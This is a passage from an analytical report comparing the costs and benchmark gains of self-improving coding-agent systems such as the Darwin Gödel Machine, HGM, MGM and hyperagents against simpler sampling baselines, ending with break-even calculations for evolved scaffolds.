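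Those points were cheap, at around $140 each. Finding the files and writing one test and one fix per task would have cost roughly $535, and the gain came from spending about $1,757 more on nine further test-and-fix pairs per task and the selection. The whole run averaged $4.58 per task, less than a single DGM attempt cost, partly because CodeMonkeys finds the files once for all ten attempts and reuses cached text.

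CodeMonkeys isn't a clean control for the DGM because people designed its scaffold. Choosing at random among its candidate fixes already scores about 45%, far above the 20% of the DGM's starting agent, so most of its advantage over that agent comes before any selection. Its result does show that someone who already had a good scaffold could pass 50% on this benchmark with a Claude model of that generation for far less than $22,000.

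More varied attempts also help. When the lab added fixes from four leading agents of the time to its own pool, coverage rose to 80.8% and the score of the selected fixes rose to 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the four alone. But selection remained the weak point, because the method closed less than half of the gap on this larger pool.

### The DGM discovered repeated sampling for itself

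The DGM's best SWE-bench agent also makes three attempts at every task, according to the code that Zhang and colleagues published. An early edit had made it retry only after an unusable fix. The final agent resets the project each time and asks for a different approach. It then runs the project's existing tests on each usable fix and picks the one that does best, with another model call to evaluate the candidates.

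The starting agent made one attempt at each bug and the best agent makes three, so part of the 30-point gain comes from extra spending per task rather than from a better scaffold. Zhang and colleagues don't report the best agent's score when it is limited to one attempt.

The order of the edits roughly limits how much choosing among three attempts can have added. That edit came after the string-replacement tool. If the tool took agent 24 to 40.5%, choosing among three attempts can account for at most the last 9.5 points of the run. At least one other change was also made in that stretch, which summarises long histories when they no longer fit in the prompt. Those last points were also the most expensive to gain.

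Choosing among several attempted fixes may add only a modest gain. A project's existing tests show whether a fix breaks something that used to work, but a fix that leaves the bug in place can pass them all. CodeMonkeys used ten attempts and new tests for each bug, and gained about 12 points over choosing at random.

Two fairly cheap experiments would separate the effects. Running the best agent with one attempt at each of the 200 tasks would cost about $1,170 at the published price. Giving the starting agent three attempts and the same selection step would cost about $3,500. If the second experiment reproduced most of the late gain, thousands of dollars of the search's cost would have gone to finding a technique researchers already knew.

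### Simple searches with the same budget

Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple baselines, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling, both of which draw whole programs from a model. The table shows how often each matched or beat a purpose-built system.

| Domain | Budget | Purpose-built rival | Independent sampling level or ahead | Sequential sampling level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
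| Bounds for mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Programs for hard optimisation problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Scaffolds for competition maths | about 50 scaffolds for sampling | ShinkaEvolve and Meta Agent Search | about level with ShinkaEvolve | not tested |

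Fully independent sampling had mixed results. Two of its four successes on the mathematical bounds were ties, and it lost to AIDE in eight of the ten competitions. Sequential sampling did better in the competitions, where building on earlier programs seems to help. Sequential sampling picks those programs at random, so its success suggests that a search can benefit from earlier work without an elaborate rule for choosing which programs to build on.

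The scaffold experiment is the closest to the DGM. Gideoni and colleagues had each method design scaffolds for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, using questions from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. They tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 questions. Independent sampling evaluated 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve about 60 and Meta Agent Search up to 90. Under the usual testing procedure, with three tries per question, the scaffolds chosen by all three methods scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. All three also did worse than asking the model five or ten times and taking the most common answer, which lost only about 5 points.

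When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the tests ten times, one run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating one run of the sampler's scaffold. They then kept the sampler's search the same but improved its testing, so that it retested the most promising scaffolds more often and chose the one most likely to beat the rest. That scaffold outperformed every scaffold found under the usual procedure and performed nearly as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

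A majority vote works on these questions because correct attempts all give the same number. Two correct bug fixes can use completely different code, so a coding agent can't choose one simply by counting matching answers. Repeated sampling is therefore a stronger baseline in maths than in software repair, which limits how far the result applies to the DGM.

Gains from expert advice in a prompt can also be mistaken for gains from a better search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for a circle-packing problem contains hints about the best arrangement. The system reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Changing the problem mattered even more in one case. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one of the mathematical problems so that a program could search a wider class of functions, every method improved on the old bound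 by the same amount, at a cost of $20.

Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at much larger budgets, and cite a later study in which a simple method stayed competitive at hundreds of dollars per experiment, which is still a small fraction of $22,000. A tie at a budget of $20 isn't strong evidence against self-improvement, because its advantage should grow with the budget.

### Designing agents without looking at earlier ones

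El and colleagues tested something close to independent sampling in a search for question-answering agents. Their "parallel" search shows the designing model the same seven hand-written agents every time and none of its own designs. The "cumulative" search adds everything the model has designed so far, and the "evolutionary" search shows only the seven best agents. The table gives test scores averaged over three runs.

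| Benchmark | Best hand-written agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Averaged over four benchmarks, the parallel search beat the best hand-written agents by 6.9 points without learning from its own designs, and the evolutionary search beat them by 6.2. Three runs are too few to rank the two searches, but there is no sign here that building on earlier designs helped much on new questions. The evolutionary search was slightly ahead on DROP and MGSM and behind on the other two benchmarks.

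El and colleagues varied what the designer sees and did not set out to compare methods at equal spending. However, of the three automatic methods, the parallel search produced the agents that were cheapest to run on average, so a larger testing budget is unlikely to explain its result.

The DGM's coding agents are harder to find by parallel search than question-answering agents are. A question-answering agent is a short program that a model can write from scratch each time. The best SWE-bench agent combines several edits to its tools and workflow, and an independent sampler would have to produce them all in one attempt. This may be why the archive mattered so much in the DGM's own comparison.

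### Writing tools during the task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the long search. Its agent starts from mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that lets a model run shell commands. The instructions allow the model to write its own tools as small scripts, and a short message after each step prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. In one task involving library catalogue records in the MARC format, the agent wrote a script to display them in readable form.

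Live-SWE-agent adds tools while it works on a bug, but the loop that calls the model stays the same, and the agent starts the next task without those tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as systems that turn experience into accumulated gains in capability. Live-SWE-agent keeps its gains only until the task ends, although Xia and colleagues hope to let it save useful tools for later tasks. It therefore tests whether an agent needs a long prior run, but because it still modifies itself, it doesn't test how well an agent does without self-modification.

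On the full SWE-bench Verified set, tool writing helped with all four models tested:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain | Extra cost for 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% at $0.04 per task | 63.0% at $0.05 | 3.2 points | about $5 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% at $0.28 | 68.4% at $0.27 | 3.4 points | about $5 saved |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% at $0.56 | 75.4% at $0.68 | 4.8 points | about $60 |
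| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% at $0.46 | 77.4% at $0.48 | 3.2 points | about $10 |

Even with Claude, the most expensive case, an extra point cost about $13. The gains are also much smaller than the DGM's, with 8% to 16% of failures removed compared with 37.5%. The starting scaffolds are hard to compare, because mini-SWE-agent with these newer models already solves most of the tasks, while the DGM began with an agent that solved a fifth.

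Xia and colleagues also compare Live-SWE-agent with the DGM on 60 tasks, where it scores 65.0% and the DGM 53.3%. The gap is seven tasks, or 11.7 points, with a standard error of about 9 points. They took the DGM's score from earlier work instead of running it again, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. They also don't give mini-SWE-agent's score on those 60 tasks, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from the tools and how much was there at the start.

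A small sample of tasks can exaggerate the gain from tool writing. On 50 randomly chosen tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent scored 62% without tool writing, 64% with the instructions alone, and 76% with both the instructions and the reminders. That 14-point gain is almost three times the 4.8-point gain on all 500 tasks.

Tool writing can also make a weak model worse. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5-nano fell from 44% to 14% because it often misunderstood what the tools were for and got stuck in a loop. A search that tests each change on a benchmark would normally reject such a harmful edit. Live-SWE-agent has no such check, so its users have to test beforehand whether their model can handle tool writing. For a capable model, a few hundred dollars would cover that test, since running Claude on 500 tasks cost about $340.

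## Whether better search and better editors lower the price of a gain

A self-modifying run can get more points for the same money if it wastes fewer tests and edits, or if its agents become better editors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) and an October 2026 study that ranks edits are all attempts to reduce waste. Each paper compares its method with other searches that also rewrite scaffolds, so a higher score shows better use of the budget but not necessarily better editors. In the most direct test of the editors, researchers took editing procedures evolved by a system called hyperagents and applied them to a new kind of task.

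### How the HGM chooses what to edit and test

The HGM rates each agent by the pooled results of its clade (the agent and its descendants). A clade that has attempted only four tasks may have a low average by chance, and always editing the clade with the best average would never reveal this. Wang and colleagues therefore choose which clade to edit partly at random.

They use Beta distributions, which are curves over the possible solve rates between 0 and 1. If the clade of agent $a$ has solved $S_a$ tasks and failed $F_a$, the HGM draws a random number

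$$\theta_a \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\tau(1+S_a),\ \tau(1+F_a)\big)$$

for every agent and edits the one with the highest number. The curve is narrow for a clade with many results and wide for one with few. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by the budget that remains. It starts at 1 and grows, which narrows all the curves, so late edits go mostly to the clades with the best records.

Suppose that early in a run, agent A's clade has solved 30 of 50 tasks, and agent B's clade, on another branch, has solved 2 of 4. The HGM draws a random number for each agent and edits the agent with the higher number. A's number comes from Beta(31, 21), which has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.07. B's comes from Beta(3, 3), which has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.19. B's number is higher 33% of the time, for example when A draws 0.57 and B draws 0.64. With only a quarter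 of the budget left, $\tau$ is 4, and B's number would be higher about 18% of the time with the same records.

The HGM picks the next agent to test with a second draw, based only on each agent's own results, and tests it on a single task. After $N$ task evaluations, it creates a new agent only if the archive holds no more than $N^{0.6}$ agents; otherwise it tests an existing one. That allows about 16 agents after 100 evaluations and 55 after 800. The DGM tests every new agent on at least 10 tasks immediately, so at the survival rate of its original SWE-bench run, 800 evaluations would cover only about 22 new agents.

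At the end, HGM returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate, a low percentile of its Beta distribution. This makes it unlikely to pick an agent that was merely lucky on a few tasks. At the first percentile, an agent that solved 4 of 4 tasks gets an estimate of 40%, while one that solved 32 of 35 gets about 75%.

### Fewer hours, and two more tasks

Wang and colleagues gave the HGM, the DGM and SICA the same starting agent and a limit of 800 task evaluations. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of the open model Qwen3-Coder wrote the edits and a small version solved the tasks.

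| Benchmark | Method | Score | CPU-hours | CPU-hours per point | Task evaluations per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | SICA | 40.0% → 50.0% | not measured | unknown | 36 |
| | DGM | 40.0% → 53.3% | 1,231 | 93 | 60 |
| | HGM | 40.0% → 56.7% | 517 | 31 | 48 |
| Polyglot subset | SICA | 20.3% → 25.4% | 572 | 112 | 157 |
| | DGM | 20.3% → 27.1% | 2,385 | 351 | 118 |
| | HGM | 20.3% → 30.5% | 347 | 34 | 78 |

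SICA's run on SWE-bench broke down after 360 evaluations because its prompts no longer fit into the model's context window. It used 36 evaluations per point, the fewest in the table, but that figure covers only the first 10 points.

The DGM used three times as many CPU-hours per point gained as the HGM on SWE-bench and ten times as many on Polyglot. Most of the difference is waiting time, because Wang and colleagues counted all the hours for which they reserved processors, and the HGM starts a new test or edit as soon as a processor is free. Idle processors don't add to the bill for model calls, so the number of task evaluations is a better guide to that bill. The DGM used 1.25 times as many evaluations per point as the HGM on SWE-bench and 1.5 times as many on Polyglot.

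Even this advantage could easily be luck, because it is only two tasks on each benchmark. On SWE-bench, the HGM's agent solved 34 of 60 tasks and the DGM's solved 32. On Polyglot, their scores correspond to 18 and 16 of 59 tasks. Wang and colleagues report one score for each method, with no margin of error.

Methods that run the same number of task evaluations can also differ in cost. With 800 evaluations, the HGM probably made more than twice as many edits as the DGM, and the more expensive model wrote them. Wang and colleagues report spending about $5,000 in total on experiments with all three methods. Even if the three SWE-bench runs used all of it, their combined gain of 40 points cost about $125 per point, far below the $733 of the original DGM run. Since the DGM was one of the three methods, cheaper models probably account for much of that drop.

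The evidence is somewhat stronger for the idea behind the HGM, that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Wang and colleagues compared each method's rating of an agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. They left the branch with the best descendant out of the HGM's rating, so that the rating could not include the score it was meant to predict. When agents with more results were given more weight, the correlation on SWE-bench was 0.78 for the HGM's rating, 0.44 for SICA's and 0.29 for the DGM's. Without the weights, the HGM's lead shrinks, and the correlations are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41. On Polyglot, the HGM's lead is large with or without the weights.

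Even with a better way of choosing agents, a longer run needed many more evaluations per point. Wang and colleagues also ran the HGM on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for 8,000 evaluations, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. That is about 980 evaluations per point, 20 times as many as on the 60 tasks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the longer run began from a simpler scaffold and a higher score, and a score on 500 tasks leaves less room for luck. The gain carried over to 207 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related set of bugs, where the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, or by 11 tasks.

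### Better evidence for each edit

The MGM, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the HGM's edits based on a single failure and adds edits based on comparisons. Some compare the same agent's attempts at two tasks. Others compare attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages, or branches of the archive, and if only one agent succeeded, the editor improves the other. When all three kinds of edit are possible, the MGM bases 10% of edits on a single failure and 45% on each kind of comparison. The comparisons need no extra task evaluations because the search has already recorded the attempts. The editor has to work out what the successful agent did differently and build that into the failing agent's own scaffold, rather than copy code between them.

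In one Polyglot run, for example, two lineages failed the same JavaScript exercise about queens on a chessboard. Descendants of one lineage learned to treat the available tests as a strict specification, down to the exact wording of error messages, and solved it. The MGM then showed one of these successful attempts to an editor working on the other lineage, and the resulting child solved the exercise too.

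Liu and colleagues gave the HGM and the MGM each 200 task evaluations and 24 edits, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B running on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Multiplying a run's hours by eight gives its GPU-hours, assuming it used all eight chips throughout.

| Benchmark | Method | Score | Gain | Hours | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | HGM | 68.3% → 73.3% | 5.0 points | 93.0 | 744 | 149 |
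| | MGM | 68.3% → 78.3% | 10.0 points | 96.1 | 769 | 77 |
| Polyglot subset | HGM | 50.8% → 77.9% | 27.1 points | 44.2 | 354 | 13 |
| | MGM | 50.8% → 93.2% | 42.4 points | 40.1 | 321 | 7.6 |

At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, each point the MGM gained cost about $154 on SWE-bench and $15 on Polyglot. The two methods took nearly the same time, so the MGM's lower price comes almost entirely from its larger gain. More compute can't explain that gain, because both methods used the same number of tests and edits, and Liu and colleagues found that the different kinds of edit used similar numbers of tokens.

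The SWE-bench result is weak evidence because the two agents are only three tasks apart, 47 against 44 out of 60. On Polyglot, the gap is nine tasks, 55 against 46 out of 59, which is more than chance in the final test would normally produce. The MGM's agent also did about as well on Polyglot tasks outside the search set. It solved 210 of all 225 tasks, so if it solved the same 55 search tasks again, it solved 155 of the other 166, or 93%. The DGM's best agent scored lower outside its search tasks.

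Liu and colleagues' ablations, which removed one kind of comparison at a time, are harder to interpret. All these runs used Polyglot and the same number of task evaluations.

| Evidence available to the editor | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One failure only (HGM) | 46 of 59 | 77.9% |
| One failure or several tasks | 44 of 59 | 74.6% |
| One failure or another lineage | 47 of 59 | 79.7% |
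| All three (MGM) | 55 of 59 | 93.2% |

Adding only the several-tasks comparison to the HGM lowered its score by two tasks, and adding only the other-lineage comparison raised it by one, but adding both raised it by nine. Liu and colleagues conclude that both comparisons contribute, because removing either one lowers the score. But either the two comparisons depend heavily on each other, or the full MGM run was lucky.

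Repeated runs would settle this, but Liu and colleagues say cost limited how many they could do, and they report no spread between runs. Luck can also affect which agent a search finally picks. With 200 evaluations and 24 edits, the average agent gets about eight tests. In the Polyglot runs, the MGM's chosen agent had solved 32 of 35 tasks, while the HGM's had been tested on only 14 and solved 10. The HGM's archive may well have contained a better agent with too few tests to show that it was better.

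Gains were smaller with a second model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is larger and specialised in coding. The starting agent solved 33.3% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The HGM raised that to 40.0% and the MGM to 41.7%, a difference of one task. Each run took about 150 hours, or about 180 GPU-hours per percentage point gained with the HGM and 140 with the MGM.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model is good at writing code but weaker at the general reasoning needed to work out why an agent failed. If so, better coding alone wouldn't make an agent a better editor, which is what the DGM's argument for self-improvement assumes. However, the MGM's gain was five tasks with this model and six with the other, so most of the difference in final scores was there from the start. (The paper's discussion gives the other model's final score as 61.7%, which is below its starting score and conflicts with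 the 78.3% in the tables.)

### Ranking edits before testing them

A new agent has no test results, so the HGM's curve for it is flat regardless of what the edit changed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) try to predict from the edit itself whether it is worth testing.

Their prediction is a weighted sum of nine numbers. One is the parent's solve rate. The other eight come from the text of the edit, which an embedding model converts into 1,536 numbers and a random projection then compresses to eight. To find the weights, each run first makes 96 edits and tests each one four times on 16 tasks. The search then has 24 rounds. In each round the model proposes eight edits, and the search tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

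The calibration uses most of the budget. Darzi and colleagues gave their version of the HGM the same total number of task evaluations, and it could use all of them for the search.

| Task evaluations spent on | Edit ranking, HumanEval+ | HGM, HumanEval+ | Edit ranking, Polyglot | HGM, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling 96 edits | 6,144 | 0 | 6,144 | 0 |
| Testing 24 parents used in the calibration | 1,152 | 0 | 1,536 | 0 |
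| Testing the starting agent | 48 | 48 | 64 | 64 |
| Testing new agents during the search | 1,152 (24 agents) | 8,448 (176 agents) | 1,536 (24 agents) | 9,216 (144 agents) |
| Total | 8,496 | 8,496 | 9,280 | 9,280 |

HumanEval+ is a set of 164 short Python problems. Darzi and colleagues held out 100 of them and 145 of the Polyglot tasks. They ran each method 12 times with each model on each benchmark, far more often than in the HGM and MGM comparisons. The table gives average scores on the held-out tasks.

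| Returned agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Best of the 96 calibration edits | 85.1% | 60.6% | 82.8% | 24.2% |
| Ranking by the parent's score alone | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| HGM | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Ranking by the edit as well | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

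The edit ranking has the highest average in all four columns, but its lead over the HGM is small. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the lead is 1.92 points, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to 4.70, so the true difference could be zero. At these averages, each held-out point took about 1,460 evaluations with the edit ranking and 2,180 with the HGM. With Claude on the same benchmark, each point took about 2,000 with either method.

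On Polyglot, the lead over the HGM is 1.2 points with Claude and 2.7 with GPT-4o. Darzi and colleagues give no intervals for these leads, but the spread between runs suggests that both intervals would include zero.

Considering the content of an edit seems to help GPT-4o. On HumanEval+, the full ranking beat ranking by parent score alone by 2.83 points (interval 0.65 to 5.01). Both had the same budget for calibration and search, so the content of the edits accounts for the difference. With Claude, the lead was 1.25 points and its interval included zero.

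Darzi and colleagues also measured the first new agent in each run, when every proposal comes from the same parent, so the parent's score can't help choose between them. Without the edit ranking, this agent's average score was between 0.6 points below and 0.2 points above the starting agent's. With the ranking, it was 1.1 to 3.2 points above. An unselected edit therefore added almost nothing on average. Choosing one of eight produced the gain, even though the predicted scores correlated only weakly with the measured ones (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect).

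These experiments provide little evidence about self-improvement. The scaffold is a short prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once, and the model gets the same brief instruction for every edit. Their HGM is also simpler than the original because it tests each new agent on all 48 or 64 search tasks at once, so it can't reduce testing by dropping weak agents early. The edit ranking was therefore compared only with HGM's way of choosing parents.

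Picking the best of the 96 calibration edits is close to independent sampling, since half of them change the starting agent directly and the rest build on just one earlier edit. It gained 1.6 to 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 to 6.6 for the HGM. The HGM had up to 50% more evaluations, but its gain was 1.5 to 2.4 times as large, so building on earlier edits probably helped.

If the edit ranking could reuse its calibrated weights across runs, each run after the first would need only 1,200 evaluations on HumanEval+ or 1,600 on Polyglot, about a sixth of the present total. Darzi and colleagues recalibrate the weights for each run, so they don't test this.

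### Do the editors themselves get better?

A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with an editing agent that can rewrite the whole program, including itself. Unlike the DGM, it has no fixed procedure for deciding what each edit should improve. The tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

*Hyperagents* runs this system on paper review and robot reward design at the same time. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs of 100 iterations each, with 95% intervals.

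| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Starting editor makes every edit, archive kept | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Editors rewrite themselves, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

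Hyperagents, which rewrite their own procedure, did significantly better than the fixed editor on both tasks, as one would expect if the editors had improved. However, their lead over a version of the DGM whose fixed procedure people had adapted to the task was small and not statistically significant.

A higher score can still come from better task agents, so the team tested editing skill separately. They had evolved agents from these runs do a new task, improving an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad maths problems. The transferred editor made every edit for 50 iterations and could not change itself. The measure, improvement@50, is the test score of the best agent the editor produced minus that of the starting agent.

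The team chose which agents to transfer by how much each agent's descendants had improved, giving less credit for gains that took more steps. The HGM also values an agent by its descendants instead of its own score.

| Editor that made the 50 edits | Median improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Starting editor, with the DGM's fixed instructions | 0.0 |
| Starting editor, free to choose what to change | 0.0 |
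| Editor from the hand-adapted DGM runs | about 0 |
| Editor from the hyperagent runs | 0.630 |

The 0.630 figure comes from The Decoder's report on the paper's first version. A transferred hyperagent also brings its evolved task agent, so the benefit might have come from a better starting point for the new job. A further control addresses this, and in the paper's later version the team attributes nearly all of the benefit to the transferred editor.

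This is the best evidence so far that a run can produce better editors, but it starts from a very low base. The first grading agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. An editor that fixed only the format would show a large improvement, so it is unclear how much of the 0.630 reflects better grading. In the median run, the starting editor didn't fix even the format in 50 attempts. The DGM's starting agent was a far more capable editor, since its edits alone produced a 19-point gain on SWE-bench. It is not known whether an editor that capable would improve as much.

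The result also does not establish that improvement speeds itself up, as the team itself says. Transferred hyperagents that kept rewriting themselves in the new task reached a higher median score than new hyperagents, but The Decoder reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of the changes that evolved in the editors helped with search. Some hyperagents kept a record of scores across generations, and others wrote notes about which earlier versions to combine. In early experiments, the system could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. According to The Decoder, its rules beat random choice but not the human-designed rule. Better editing and better search are hard to separate here because a hyperagent can improve its own search.

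The comparison also gave every editor the same number of edits, but the amount of testing could differ widely. In the maths test, a new agent attempts 10 tasks and goes on to 100 only if it does well enough. Over 50 iterations, an editor would use 500 task evaluations if all its agents failed the first stage and 5,000 if they all passed. With the same number of task evaluations, the starting editor could therefore have made up to ten times as many edits.

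An evolved editor may also do more work per edit. Wang and colleagues found an HGM agent that had rewritten itself to make several rounds of changes in a single self-modification step. Its edits may be better, but a comparison that counts only steps would leave out the cost of the extra model calls.

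## Whether the gain is worth its price after the run

Cost per point counts only the final score as a return on the money spent, but a run also produces a scaffold that people can go on using with other models and on other tasks. Each later use spreads the cost of the run further if the scaffold keeps its advantage there; otherwise, the only return is a score on one benchmark.

### Moving a scaffold to other models and tasks

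The simplest test is to keep the scaffold fixed and change the model. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the best agents from both DGM runs, and Liu and colleagues ran it on the MGM's SWE-bench agent. For each scaffold, the first row of the table shows the model that solved the tasks during the search.

| Scaffold | Model | Test tasks | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
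| DGM, SWE-bench run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200 SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |
| | o3-mini | 200 SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 points |
| DGM, Polyglot run | o3-mini | 225 Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 points |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 225 Polyglot | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 points |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 225 Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 points |
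| MGM, SWE-bench run | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 SWE-bench | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 points |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 SWE-bench | 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 SWE-bench | 45.0% | 75.0% | 30.0 points |

On SWE-bench, all three models scored about 20% with the DGM's starting scaffold, and between 33% and 59.5% with the evolved one. The starting scaffold seems to have held the stronger models back, perhaps because its editor could only overwrite whole files. Upgrading from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet while keeping the starting scaffold would not have raised the score.

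The Polyglot results show the opposite pattern, with the three models starting far apart and ending within about 6 points of each other. The run may mostly have fixed things that o3-mini did badly and the Claude models already did well. Zhang and colleagues cite the Claude results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but each Claude gain is about three tasks out of 225, a difference that could easily be chance. Switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet while keeping the starting scaffold raised the score to 32.0%, slightly more than the whole run achieved.

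The MGM's scaffold helped both DeepSeek models more than the model it evolved with. But the test used the same 60 tasks that guided the search, so it doesn't show whether the scaffold helps on new tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each DGM agent on the other benchmark. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, 14.7 points above the starting agent and nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent, a gain that could be due to chance. The more expensive SWE-bench run therefore produced the more general scaffold. An agent evolved only on Python tasks also did about as well in other languages as an agent evolved on all of them.

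Liu and colleagues took scaffolds evolved on Polyglot and tested them on parts of SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks. The MGM's scaffold raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7% on Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on Multilingual. The HGM's scaffold, which had gained 27 points on Polyglot, lost 3.4 points on Pro and gained 1.6 on Multilingual. Judging by the scores, each test had about 60 tasks, so the differences are only a few tasks, but they show that a large gain during the search can almost disappear on other benchmarks.

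Most of the gain can carry over to new tasks of the same kind. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that an evolved scaffold raised a small model's score by 0.143 on the development tasks and 0.133 on held-out tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How many tasks repay the run

Let $C$ be the cost of the run, $\Delta p$ the increase in the chance of solving a task, $V$ the value of a solved task and $\Delta c$ the extra cost of running the evolved agent on one task. Each use then brings in $\Delta p\cdot V-\Delta c$ more than the starting agent would, and the run pays for itself after

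$$n^*=\frac{C}{\Delta p\cdot V-\Delta c}$$

tasks. If the extra running cost is at least as large as the added value, it never does.

If a solved task saves a developer half an hour, it is worth $75 at $150 an hour, the wage that the AI-testing research organisation METR (2026) uses for a junior AI researcher. The DGM's 30-point gain then adds $22.50 per task on average, so the $22,000 run pays for itself after 978 tasks.

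That calculation assumes both agents cost the same to run. But the best agent makes three attempts at each task, so it could cost about three times as much as the starting agent. If the starting agent costs $5.83 per task, the best agent would cost $11.66 more per task, and the break-even point would rise to about 2,030 tasks.

| Value of a solved task | No extra running cost | $5.83 extra per task | $11.66 extra per task |
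|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 2,930 tasks | 13,200 tasks | never |
| $75 | 980 tasks | 1,320 tasks | 2,030 tasks |
| $150 | 490 tasks | 560 tasks | 660 tasks |

The break-even point also depends on how much of the gain carries over to new tasks. If the 30-point gain on SWE-bench shrank in the same proportion as the gain on Polyglot, it would fall to 21 points. With a solved task worth $75 and an extra cost of $11.66 per task attempted, the run would then need about 5,400 tasks to break even instead of 2,030.

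Running costs may matter less with newer models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that on the longest tasks current frontier models can complete half the time, they cost roughly 3% as much as a person. At that rate, each attempt at a task a person would do for $75 costs about $2.25, so two extra attempts cost $4.50. The break-even point would then be about 1,220 tasks.

All these figures compare the evolved agent with the deliberately simple one that the run started from, but most users had a better alternative to that starting agent. OpenHands was free to download and roughly level with the DGM's agent, so for someone who could use it, the DGM's agent added no value to justify the $22,000 cost. Similarly, the HGM's scaffold with GPT-5 scored 57.0% on SWE-bench Lite, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as level with the best hand-built agents. A run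 is worth more in a field where nobody has built a good agent yet.

El and colleagues calculated break-even points for their question-answering agents without putting a value on an answer. They asked when the designed agent's cost per correct answer, including the cost of designing it, falls below that of the best hand-written agent. If the hand-written agent costs $c_0$ per question and answers a share $p_0$ correctly, and the designed one costs $c_1$ and answers $p_1$, this happens after

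$$n=\frac{C}{\dfrac{p_1}{p_0}\,c_0-c_1}$$

questions. The designed agent can repay its cost only if its running cost rises by a smaller percentage than its score.

On DROP and MMLU, the agents from the parallel search, which did not use its earlier designs, broke even after about 15,000 questions. No other combination of benchmark and search method broke even at any number of questions. The parallel search's largest gain was on MGSM, where its agent scored about 35% higher than the best hand-written one. Since even that agent never broke even, it must have cost at least about 35% more per question than the hand-written one.

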